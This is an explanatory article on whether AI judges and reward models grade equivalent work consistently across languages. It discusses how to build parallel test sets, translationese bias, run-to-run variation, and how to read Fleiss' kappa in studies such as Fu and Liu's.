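# Consistency of AI Grading and Feedback Across Languages

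## What it means for AI to judge the same work differently by language

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now mark exam answers, comment on essays and rate other models' replies, and they do so in many languages. A model is consistent across languages if it gives equivalent work the same judgment whichever language the work is in. Consistency matters most when a score decides, for example, who passes a course or which reply a chatbot may show to its users.

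An early case of inconsistency comes from two university exams. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) had ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 versions of June and July 2023) assess 21 master's students' answers to a data science exam in English and 34 bachelor's students' answers to an information systems exam in German. Using English instructions for both exams, they gave ChatGPT the question and the answer, asked how good the answer was, and required a reply that began with one of seven labels, from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad", followed by an explanation. ChatGPT lowered its rating of some German answers, citing grammar and spelling, but did not do this with the English answers. Students with poor English tended to fare better with ChatGPT than with their own examiner.

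The case cannot show that German was the cause. Different students took different exams, and the German questions required longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. The German answers also came with English instructions, so the mismatch between the languages may have mattered more than the use of German. To separate these explanations, a tester needs the same items in several languages, matched in meaning.

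### The basic terms

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or criticise a piece of work, as ChatGPT was in the exam study. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. A reward model also judges responses, but developers train it to output a single number for quality, which they then use to train or filter other models. For a question about a tax form, it might output 1.8 for a clear reply and −0.6 for an evasive one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that receive only the request and the response, with no written criteria.

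In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single piece of work a score, such as 7 out of 10 for an essay, or a yes/no verdict. In pairwise comparison, it decides which of two pieces is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample instructions for both, and its pointwise version asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Grading depends on pointwise scoring, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out, because a grade is an absolute judgment of one student's work. Pairwise comparison is common in model evaluation and in training from AI feedback, both of which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as uses.

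A rubric is the set of written criteria by which a judge scores work. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the result on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose physics students have to calculate how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres from rest, and explain why a heavier stone would take the same time if air resistance is negligible. A ten-mark rubric might give 3 marks for the right equation, 3 for the time with its unit and 4 for the explanation. A student who gets the equation and the time right but only half the explanation earns 3 + 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.

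A low-resource language has little text available for training models. Yoruba is a standard example. Studies draw the boundary differently. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research papers, counts Swahili, Thai and Indonesian as low-resource. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, sort languages into four tiers and put Swahili in the second-lowest.

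### Where AI judges are in use

Universities increasingly use language models for grading and feedback, as Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) note in *Beyond Score Accuracy*. In Singapore, geography teachers can use Markly, an Education Ministry tool that drafts comments on essays. The ministry is also piloting it for English, history and social studies. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions before students see any feedback.

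New Zealand has gone further. Klinkum (2025), chief executive of its qualifications authority, NZQA, writes in *Embracing AI in student assessments* that NZQA used an automated marker for a national writing assessment that more than 55,000 students sat in May 2025. Human markers check results, especially near the pass boundary (NZQA, *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). NZQA describes the technology only as machine learning and natural language processing, so it may not be an AI judge in the sense used here. In England, by contrast, the exam regulator, Ofqual, did not allow AI to be the only marker as of January 2026, though Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, saw promise in using AI to check the quality of human marking.

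Developers also use AI judges and reward models to evaluate other AI systems. Zhou and colleagues list benchmarking, safety audits, filters on a model's output, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that pushes a model towards high-reward responses. Few studies focus on multilingual use. In a large archive of language-technology research, *Challenges and Recommendations* counts 650 papers that mention AI judges and only 33 that focus on multilingual or low-resource settings.

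### Four places where language enters

Suppose the student answers the falling-stone question in Swahili, so the work language is Swahili. The teacher types "Mark this answer out of ten" in English, so the request language is English. The exam board's marking criteria are also in English, which makes English the rubric language, but the board could issue them in Swahili without changing the request language. The feedback language is the language of the comment the AI returns, which may be Swahili, to match the answer, or English, to match the request.

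Each of the four can vary independently. With two languages, there are sixteen possible combinations for a single answer, and testing one does not show how the judge behaves in the others. In the 2023 exams, the work language changed from English to German while the request stayed in English, and there was no rubric. Translating the request into German as well would have tested a different combination, and the complaints about spelling might have become rarer or more frequent.

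Studies do not always vary the four separately. Mehrabi and colleagues compare English instructions with a version that puts the instructions, rubric and score definitions in the language of the work. Schools could realistically face that choice, but because the instructions and rubric change together, the comparison cannot show which of them affected a score. Model answers raise the same difficulty, since a judge that compares a Swahili answer with an English model answer is working across two languages even if everything else is in Swahili.

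### Three ways to fail

Suppose next that the teacher collects four answers to the question, gets a careful translator to prepare each one in English and in Swahili, and has an AI judge grade all eight versions. The teacher's own mark counts as correct. The numbers in the following tables are invented.

A score shift is a systematic difference in the scores that equivalent work receives in two languages:

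| Answer | Teacher's mark | AI score, English | AI score, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Every Swahili version gets two marks more than the English version. The judge is equally accurate in both languages, since its English scores are one mark below the teacher's and its Swahili scores are one mark above. It also ranks the four answers correctly in each language, so a pairwise test within either language would not detect a problem. But with a pass mark of 6, three Swahili answers pass and only one English answer does. Zhou and colleagues compare such shifts to restaurant ratings, where 3.5 stars on Tabelog, a Japanese review site, can indicate an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. For AI judges, they measured a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on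 a five-point scale.

Verdicts can also differ item by item without a common direction:

| Answer | Teacher's mark | AI score, English | AI score, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Now the averages match, every score is again off by one, and two answers pass in each language. But C and D pass in English, while B and D pass in Swahili, so the student who wrote C passes in English and fails in Swahili. A tester who looked only at averages or pass rates would find no problem with this judge. Some variation of this kind has nothing to do with language, because a language model may score the same text differently on two occasions, as Williamson notes. The tester therefore also has to run the English answers through the judge twice and measure how much the scores vary.

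Lower accuracy in one language is harder to isolate. If an answer and its translation deserve the same mark, and the judge gives both the same score, then it is equally right or equally wrong about both. Accuracy can fall by itself only where the correct mark differs. Say that the English paper lets students round g, the acceleration of a falling object, to 10 m/s², while the Swahili paper comes from another exam board, which requires 9.8 and takes off a mark for rounding. Answers B and C round:

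| Answer | Teacher's mark, English paper | AI score, English | Teacher's mark, Swahili paper | AI score, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This judge would pass any test of consistency because it gives identical scores in the two languages. Its scores are right for every English answer but wrong for half of the Swahili ones, and it passes answer C on the Swahili paper when that answer should fail. Finding the error requires comparing its scores with those of a marker who knows the Swahili paper.

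Accuracy can also drop simply because the model reads one language less well. If the judge makes mistakes in Swahili that it doesn't make in English, its verdicts on parallel answers will be inconsistent, and its scores will also shift if the mistakes mostly lean one way. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) lists a judge's competence, calibration and cultural assumptions as things that may vary by language. Calibration is the match between the quality of an answer and its score. The first table shows a calibration fault, and the last shows a misplaced local assumption.

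### When a difference is legitimate

Mehrabi and colleagues say a judge's scores should ideally reflect the quality of the work and not its language. Ofqual's conditions for English qualifications similarly call for criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. Both principles allow scores to differ between languages when the difference follows from something the assessment is meant to measure.

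A language exam partly measures how well students use the language. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean writing rubric that gives 50 of its 100 points to expression, which covers spelling, sentence construction and natural phrasing. A student who writes better English than Korean should score lower on that rubric than on an equivalent English rubric, even if the two essays make the same points. A stiff translation of a good essay should also lose marks.

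Language errors in a physics exam should not lower the mark unless they make the student's meaning unclear. If the grammar leaves it unclear whether the student thinks the heavier stone lands first, the answer loses marks for its physics. Schneider and colleagues make this point about human examiners, who have to grade what is on the page and may not guess too freely at what the student meant. How unclear an answer must be before it loses marks should be the same in every language.

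By that standard, the deductions in the German exam look unjustified. The subject was information systems, and Schneider and colleagues observe that short-answer grading focuses on content, whereas essay scoring emphasises style and structure. But the instructions contained no rubric and didn't say whether spelling counts, and ChatGPT sometimes treated spelling differently in German than in English. One line in the instructions could have stated the rule, though only a test would show whether the model followed it. Markly offers another safeguard by grouping comments on content separately from comments on language use, so a teacher can tell them apart.

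Local practice is the other source of legitimate differences. One rubric in *MENLO* (2025) rewards a response for the formality and layout that local readers expect of a letter or an application form, and those expectations vary from place to place. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted medical rubrics to Japanese practice instead of only translating them. For example, it added Japan's emergency number, 119, and replaced American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. An answer that deserves full credit under the original criteria can deserve less in Japan, and vice versa.

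Such differences depend on the country or exam board more than on the language. Advice in Spanish to call 112 in an emergency is right in Spain, but in Mexico the number is 911. The Spanish text alone doesn't establish which number should earn the mark, so an AI judge needs a request or rubric that names the country.

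## Preparing the same work in several languages

As with the 2023 exams, scores from different students cannot isolate a language effect, because one group may have written better answers. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of the student and language differences combined, but does not separate them. Using parallel material, meaning the same answers in every language, removes differences between students from the comparison.

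### Translating or generating the texts

Using a professional translator who knows the subject gives the closest match but is the most expensive method, because someone has to work through every item in every language. Good translators also correct faults in the writing. If a translator turns a student's ambiguous sentence into a clear Swahili one, the Swahili answer is better than the original, so the tester has to ask the translator to keep the faults.

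Machine translation costs little and takes minutes, but its errors become part of the test. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used Azure Translate to put teaching tasks into six languages. They read some of the output and found it decent but harder to follow than the English. They warn that a drop in performance from English to Telugu might therefore come from the translation and not the model. As a partial check, they suggest that if at least one model does well on a task in a language, the translation was probably good enough for that task.

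Newer systems translate better, though not always as well as a person. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, collected 600 English subtitle sentences that an older system, OPUS-MT, had translated awkwardly into Swedish. One native speaker wrote better versions, and a second compared them with translations by GPT-5. GPT-5's version was as good as the human one in about 40% of cases, better in 6%, and worse in the rest. Because these sentences had already proved difficult for one system, GPT-5 should do better on ordinary text.

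A tester who doesn't read the target language can have a second system translate the text back into English and compare the result with the original. This back-translation check takes little effort and catches missing sentences and changed numbers, but it can miss literal translation. For example, one of the subtitles says that a house has "good bones", and OPUS-MT translated this as *Den har bra ben*, which loses the idiom in Swedish but would look perfect if translated back word for word.

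The tester can also skip translation and have a language model write the work in each language from the same instructions. This produces thousands of texts cheaply, but the model may not write equally well in every language.

### M-RewardBench

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 items for testing reward models, into 23 languages with Google Translate. Each item has a request, a better response and a worse one. People evaluated the translations, and the team removed items that contained several errors or depended on English. One removed item asked for two rhymes for "moon", and another asked for corrections to the grammar of an English sentence. About 2,870 items per language remained, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

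The better response also has to remain better after translation. To check this, the team asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the two responses in a sample of items. Their choices matched the original labels 80% to 87% of the time before the team refined the set and 94% to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful response on a safety item. The team settled these by talking to the annotators and updating the labels, so the later figures are not an independent check.

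Reward models were 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate with Google's translations than with those of a weaker system, NLLB 3.3B. The team did not try human translations. Zhou and colleagues, who measured their score shifts on this set, describe it as professionally translated by humans, but its creators say they used Google Translate. Zhou and colleagues were therefore comparing original English texts with machine translations in every other language. Any gap between English and another language may be partly an effect of translation, although that alone would not explain why Hindi scores higher than Italian.

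### Do judges prefer translated text?

Translationese is the set of features that mark a text as translated, such as borrowed word order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether AI judges favour it. They took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading-comprehension set, with ten languages each from the high-, mid- and low-resource tiers. For each human reference text they made a rival by machine-translating it into another language and back, and they kept the two within 5% of each other in length. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. Severity, their measure of the bias, counts only the pairs on which the judge made the same choice both times:

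severity = pairs where it chose the machine version both times ÷ pairs where it made the same choice both times

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of those 160, severity is 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25. A judge that chose at random would average 0.5.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, severity was lowest in high-resource languages and rose as resources shrank. In a harder version of the test, the researchers also edited the machine text to contain a factual or logical error, which made the human text the right choice. An untuned Qwen3 model produced these average severities on Belebele, on the instruction-following set Aya and on the news-summary set XL-Sum:

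| Dataset | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |

The trend is the same in all three, but the paper overstates it by describing the judges as systematically favouring machine text. Severity stayed below 0.5 in every language, so the judges usually preferred the human text. The highest figure, 0.472 for Yoruba on Aya, is close to what a judge would get by guessing if it read Yoruba too poorly to tell the texts apart, so in the weakest languages severity may partly measure reading ability. Another reason for doubt is that in the paper's samples from Aya and XL-Sum, the flawed text is the human text with a few words changed, which leaves little translationese for a judge to prefer.

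Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that judges favour text that the model represents internally in much the same way as English. The second is that they favour wording that is easy to predict from an English translation. The measure of predictability is the average surprisal of a text's T tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

surprisal = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | English translation, earlier tokens)

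When the judge chose the machine text, that text tended to have low surprisal compared with the human one. The researchers suspect that both habits come from training, first on mostly English text and then on translated or synthetic text in other languages. Their evidence is correlational, and they concede that tracing the bias to particular training data is difficult. The case for the first cause is also weaker than it looks. The main text reports that machine versions won more often when they were closer to English than the human versions were, while an appendix describes the opposite relation. (They also trained a judge to resist the bias.)

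The Swedish study by Kunz and colleagues gives some independent support. It found that smaller language models often preferred the translationese phrasing, and more so when the prompt included the English source. A tester should therefore leave the English original out of the prompt when the judge scores a translation.

### Translating in both directions

Suppose a tester translates English answers into Swahili and the Swahili versions score 0.6 marks higher. Some of that may be a language effect and some a bonus for translated text. To separate them, the tester also needs answers that students wrote in Swahili, translated into English. Let L be the amount that Swahili adds to a score and T the amount that being a translation adds. The Swahili score minus the English score is then:

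- L + T for answers first written in English
- L − T for answers first written in Swahili

If the two gaps are 0.6 and 0.2, L is 0.4 and T is 0.2. This assumes that translation adds the same amount in both languages. If it adds more in Swahili, as the results by resource level suggest it might, the estimate of L will be too high by half the difference. T can be negative, for instance when a rubric rewards natural expression and the judge rightly marks down a stiff translation. Zhang and colleagues tested only pairwise choices, so testers have to measure T for pointwise scores themselves.

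A dataset translated only from English, such as M-RewardBench, cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of translation. Comparing two of the translated languages is safer than comparing either with English, though translation quality may still differ between them.

### Generating the same work: the Finno-Ugric study

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six language models write customer-support dialogues directly in English and three related Finno-Ugric languages (Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian) instead of translating them. The models drew on the same industries, customer problems and dialogue lengths in every language. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that if only the language changes, the ranking of the six models should stay the same.

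They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs, so if two languages order three of those pairs differently, τ is (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6. For grammar, readability and fluency, τ was at least 0.70 between the Finno-Ugric languages. For coherence (whether the questions and answers fit together logically), the researchers report values near or below zero and conclude that the judge does not apply the same standard across languages.

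The paper's own numbers do not support that. For Finnish and Hungarian, τ is −0.17 in the main text and +0.28 in an appendix. The six models also rank in almost the same order by average coherence score in all three languages. The Estonian and Finnish orders differ only in the top two places, where GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are at most 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 3.

Rankings were less stable on another measure, which required the judge to work out the settings behind each dialogue, such as the industry and whether the support agent was junior or senior. The Estonian and Finnish rankings disagreed on 9 of the 15 pairs. But when six judges tried this in Finnish, they got the junior-or-senior question right only 48% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing rather than from the change of language.

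Identical instructions may not have produced equally good work in each language. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 1.61 out of 4 for grammar in Estonian, 2.22 in Finnish and 3.96 in English. It may write worse Estonian, in which case the judge's lower scores were correct. Chung and Freienthal cite stable similarity scores as evidence of comparable content, but those scores measure how much one model's dialogues resemble each other, which reflects variety more than quality.

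Native speakers who read 100 of the Estonian dialogues found most of them coherent but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English, so generated text can contain translationese too. The researchers acknowledge that it may also lack the variety of real customers' writing. Only the Estonian dialogues had human ratings. Generated text is an inexpensive way to look for unstable rankings, but it cannot establish a score shift unless people first confirm that the work is equally good in each language.

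### Planting the same flaw in every language

The English dialogues in that study averaged between 2.90 and 2.99 out of 3 for coherence, which left almost no room for differences to show. A set of only good work has the same problem, and a judge that gives everything 9 out of 10 would look perfectly consistent on it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety ratings, where judges gave most responses the same label, such as "safe", and so appeared to agree more reliably than they did.

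Gupta and colleagues machine-translated English sentences, automatically replaced one word in each translation with a random word from another sentence, and had models grade the original and damaged translations from 1 to 5. A model succeeded if it gave the damaged translation a strictly lower grade. Random grading would succeed 40% of the time.

The same method can produce different kinds of flaws in different languages. The damaged Arabic version of "It is a kind of tomato" is fluent but means "This is a kind of apple". In Czech, the word for "mother" replaced the verb, making the sentence ungrammatical. A judge might detect the Czech error more easily even if it is equally proficient in both languages.

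Errors of meaning are easier to match. In the falling-stone question from the previous section, the correct time is √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.8), or about 2.0 seconds. A student who forgets the square root gets 4.1. The tester can change only this number in every version, and each will lose the same marks under the rubric. The change is best made after translation, because a translator or translation model might correct the mistake. If the error is expressed in words, such as a claim that the heavier stone lands first, a reader of each language should confirm that it is equally obvious.

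Grammar mistakes are harder to match across languages. Leaving out "the" is an error in English, but Swahili has no articles. If the rubric covers grammar, teachers of each language can choose typical mistakes that they consider equally serious.

### Judging each text several times

Verdicts on an unchanged text can vary considerably from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeated pairwise comparisons on 29 tasks, and their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on one reasoning question was 56%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. If a tester ran the judge once on each text and the English and Swahili verdicts differed on 14% of items, run-to-run variation might explain the entire difference.

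The judge needs to grade both the English and the Swahili answers more than once, because its marks may vary more between runs in Swahili. Suppose two runs on the same English answer differ by 0.5 marks on average, and two runs on the same Swahili answer by 0.7. Ordinary variation can then explain a difference of 0.6 between an English run and a Swahili run, but a difference of 1.1 probably has another cause as well.

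Rewording an answer can also change its score. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges scored rephrasings of the same text inconsistently. Since every translation is a rewording, a stricter baseline includes some answers reworded in their original language.

Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces the randomness in its output, which makes repeated runs more alike but doesn't remove differences between languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this with AI agents that use software tools. At temperature zero, the agents became more consistent within each language, while agreement between languages stayed the same. The gap between within-language consistency and cross-language agreement grew from about 0.09 to 0.21, so randomness had been masking part of the language effect.

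### A small test set

This specification tests one judge on the falling-stone question in English and Swahili:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 20 written in English and 20 in Swahili, most of them worth 3 to 8 marks out of 10 |
| Translations | Each answer into the other language: a machine draft that a native speaker revises without improving the physics |
| Checks | A second bilingual reader compares the meaning, and a native speaker who has not seen the original marks unnatural phrases |
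| Planted flaws | 10 answers from each group, copied in both languages with one matched error |
| Rewordings | 10 English originals reworded in English and 10 Swahili originals reworded in Swahili |
| Held constant | Model version, temperature, English request, English rubric and whole marks from 0 to 10 |
| Runs | 5 per text, each in a new conversation |

The full set has 140 texts: 80 original and translated answers, 40 texts with planted flaws and 20 rewordings. Grading each text five times gives 700 judgments. The marking scale must stay the same throughout because changing it can change the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that the share of scores that differed by more than 10 between numerical scales ranged from 5.3% for one judge to 99.1% for another. The rate of disagreement also varied with the language of evaluation.

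The 40 unaltered pairs are enough to detect a fairly large shift. If the difference in marks between the two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √40, or 0.46 marks. The shift Zhou and colleagues found would be about 1 to 1.25 marks on this scale, well outside that margin. Halving the margin would take 160 pairs.

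## Measuring whether verdicts agree across languages

The simplest measure of an AI judge's consistency across languages is the share of language pairs in which its pass/fail verdicts on the same answer match. Some verdicts will match by chance, though. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random in every language would give matching verdicts 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Most studies therefore report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

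### Fleiss' kappa

Joseph Fleiss, an American statistician, introduced kappa for several raters in 1971, with psychiatrists diagnosing the same patients as his example. To apply it to an AI judge, researchers treat each language version as a rater. The English verdicts count as one rater's and the Swahili verdicts as another's, although the same model gave both. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as:

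κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ, the observed agreement, is the share of language pairs with matching verdicts, averaged over all answers. Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. If p is the share of all verdicts that are passes, then Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². With more than two possible verdicts, Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share.

Here is an invented example with six answers to the falling-stone question in three languages:

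| Answer | English | German | Swahili | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | fail | 3 of 3 |
| B | fail | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
| D | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| E | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| F | fail | fail | fail | 3 of 3 |

The verdicts match in 14 of the 18 pairs, so Pₒ is 0.78. Half of the verdicts are passes, so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.56, which means agreement beyond chance was 56% of the maximum possible.

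Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. Suppose all six answers are good and the judge passes them in every language, except that it fails B in Swahili and C in German. The verdicts still match in 14 of 18 pairs. But 16 of the 18 verdicts are now passes, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.80, and kappa drops from 0.56 to −0.125.

The same thing happens with real data. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of language models as sources of political information, used three AI judges. All three agreed on 93.0% of the questions about impartiality and 92.5% of those about epistemic calibration, which is roughly whether a reply is as certain as the evidence allows. Kappa was 0.29 for impartiality and 0.89 for calibration. It differed because the pass rates were 96.6% for impartiality and 35.9% for calibration. The same arithmetic applies when the verdicts being compared come from different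 languages instead of different models.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Moons and Vandervieren report that Kilem Gwet objects to estimating chance agreement from all the verdicts, as if every one were random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the things being rated are nearly all alike. Their point gives anyone testing an AI judge another reason to include flawed answers alongside good ones.

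### Fu and Liu's 2025 experiment

The best-known measurements of this kind come from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They tested five models that now belong to earlier generations: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use. The material covered 25 languages and five tasks, each with its own parallel dataset:

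- reading comprehension (XQuAD, 1,191 items per language)
- school mathematics (MGSM, 250)
- translation from English (WMT23, 196)
- the next line of a conversation (XDailyDialog, 996)
- summaries (WikiLingua, 142)

The instructions were in English and named the language of the work. The judge had to call each answer correct or incorrect in one version of the test and grade it from 1 to 5 in the other. In both versions, it had to justify its verdict in a sentence or two.

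Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3 in their abstract and conclude that language models are not yet reliable for evaluating multilingual output. The figures in their results table are lower, averaging 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent model overall, and its highest kappa was 0.54, for yes/no verdicts on summaries.

Agreement with English varied by language. In reading comprehension, kappa between the English verdicts and the Spanish and German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. In mathematics, Llama's Telugu verdicts agreed with its English ones no more than chance would predict (kappa 0.002). Fu and Liu suggest that the models had seen more text in European languages and that closeness to English also helps.

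Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Across versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, kappa showed no steady trend, and the 14-billion version beat the largest on translation. Aya Expanse improved with size, but only slightly on translation. Fu and Liu also found no clear advantage from Aya's multilingual training, though the comparison is weak because Aya differs from the other models in much more than its training languages. Aya's average yes/no kappa was 0.27, the same as for Qwen 2.5, a model more than twice its size.

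Asking for an explanation helped a little. When GPT-4o graded reading answers and translations, its kappa was higher with a justification than without one in all four comparisons. In the largest gain it rose from 0.25 to 0.32, and in the other three by 0.015 or less. Replacing a general rubric with detailed rules for each grade lowered kappa in three comparisons out of four. (Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote among three models, which usually beat the least consistent of the three.)

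*Challenges and Recommendations* still cites the headline average of about 0.3 as evidence that the reliability of AI judges depends on the language. It lists only two of the 33 papers it surveys as having checked a judge's internal consistency, and one of them is Fu and Liu's.

### Why those kappas are so low

Every answer in the experiment was correct. Fu and Liu gave the judges the reference answers from each dataset because these already existed in matching form in every language, and they note that parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. A good judge should have marked every answer correct. More accurate judges therefore gave more lopsided verdicts, which left less room for agreement beyond chance, the quantity kappa measures.

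GPT-3.5's results on reading comprehension show how large the effect is. It accepted 97.67% of the answers, and its kappa was 0.14. Chance agreement was therefore:

Pₑ = 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

Pₒ = Pₑ + κ(1 − Pₑ) = 0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046 = 0.961

So GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in about 96% of language pairs, even though its kappa was only 0.14. Under Landis and Koch's widely used labels, 0.14 counts as "slight" agreement, which can mislead readers into thinking that the verdicts usually changed with the language. Landis and Koch based these labels on opinion, and the labels don't account for how lopsided the verdicts are.

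The low kappa is still informative. The same two numbers imply that when GPT-3.5 rejected an answer in one language, it rejected that answer in another language only about 16% of the time. A student with a correct answer would rarely have been marked wrong, but whether it happened depended largely on the language or on luck. Fu and Liu do not compare the languages with repeated runs in a single language, so their figures cannot separate the effect of language from chance.

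The same calculation for other yes/no results in their table gives very different levels of agreement:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Language pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, reading | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
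| GPT-3.5, summaries | 56.1% | 0.17 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 on reading and Llama on translation have almost the same kappa, but GPT-3.5's verdicts agree in 96% of pairs and Llama's in only 58%. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the table, 0.54, yet its verdicts agree less often than those of GPT-3.5 with a kappa of 0.14.

Some of the disagreement was therefore real. In five of the 25 yes/no results, verdicts matched in fewer than two-thirds of language pairs, when chance alone would have produced a little over half. These were Llama on translation, mathematics and summaries; GPT-3.5 on summaries; and Aya on mathematics. The mathematics results are the strongest evidence, since a correct sum is correct in any language. On translation, a judge may have been right to accept the German reference and reject the Czech one if the Czech translation was worse.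 Whether a summary is "correct" is also partly a matter of taste, and Fu and Liu suspect that GPT-4o rejected more answers because it applied a stricter standard.

The weak results for low-resource languages are harder to interpret. Fu and Liu report kappas for individual languages but not the share of answers that each judge accepted in them, so readers can't tell how often the verdicts matched. Their finding that accurate judges are not always more consistent is also hard to interpret. The correlation between accuracy and kappa ranged from −0.5 to 0.7 across the five tasks, with only five models in each. When every answer is correct, a judge that makes fewer mistakes can easily have a lower kappa, even though its verdicts match more often.

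### Other ways to measure agreement

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa for lopsided verdicts. It has the same form as kappa, but when there are two possible verdicts it estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of verdicts in one category. This estimate is small when nearly all verdicts are the same. *Polistemics* therefore reports AC1 alongside kappa. For its impartiality questions, AC1 was about 0.95 in German, Dutch and English, while the overall kappa was 0.29.

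For GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension, AC1 would be 0.96, which is closer to most people's idea of 96% agreement. But AC1 barely depends on whether a judge rejects the same answers in every language, which matters a great deal to the students who wrote them. If GPT-3.5's rejections had fallen on answers at random in each language, AC1 would still have been 0.95. Testers also can't interpret AC1 on the scale used for kappa, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out.

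Raw agreement alone has the same weakness, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* recommends reporting it together with a measure that corrects for chance. The tester should also report the share of answers accepted in each language, since a reader cannot interpret kappa without it. If all the verdicts are identical, kappa cannot be calculated because its numerator and denominator are both zero. A judge that accepted every answer in Fu and Liu's data would be perfectly accurate, but its kappa could not be calculated.

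A better remedy is to change the test material so that the judge should accept about half the answers and reject the rest. Chance agreement is then close to 0.5 for any competent judge, and kappa and raw agreement lead to much the same conclusions.

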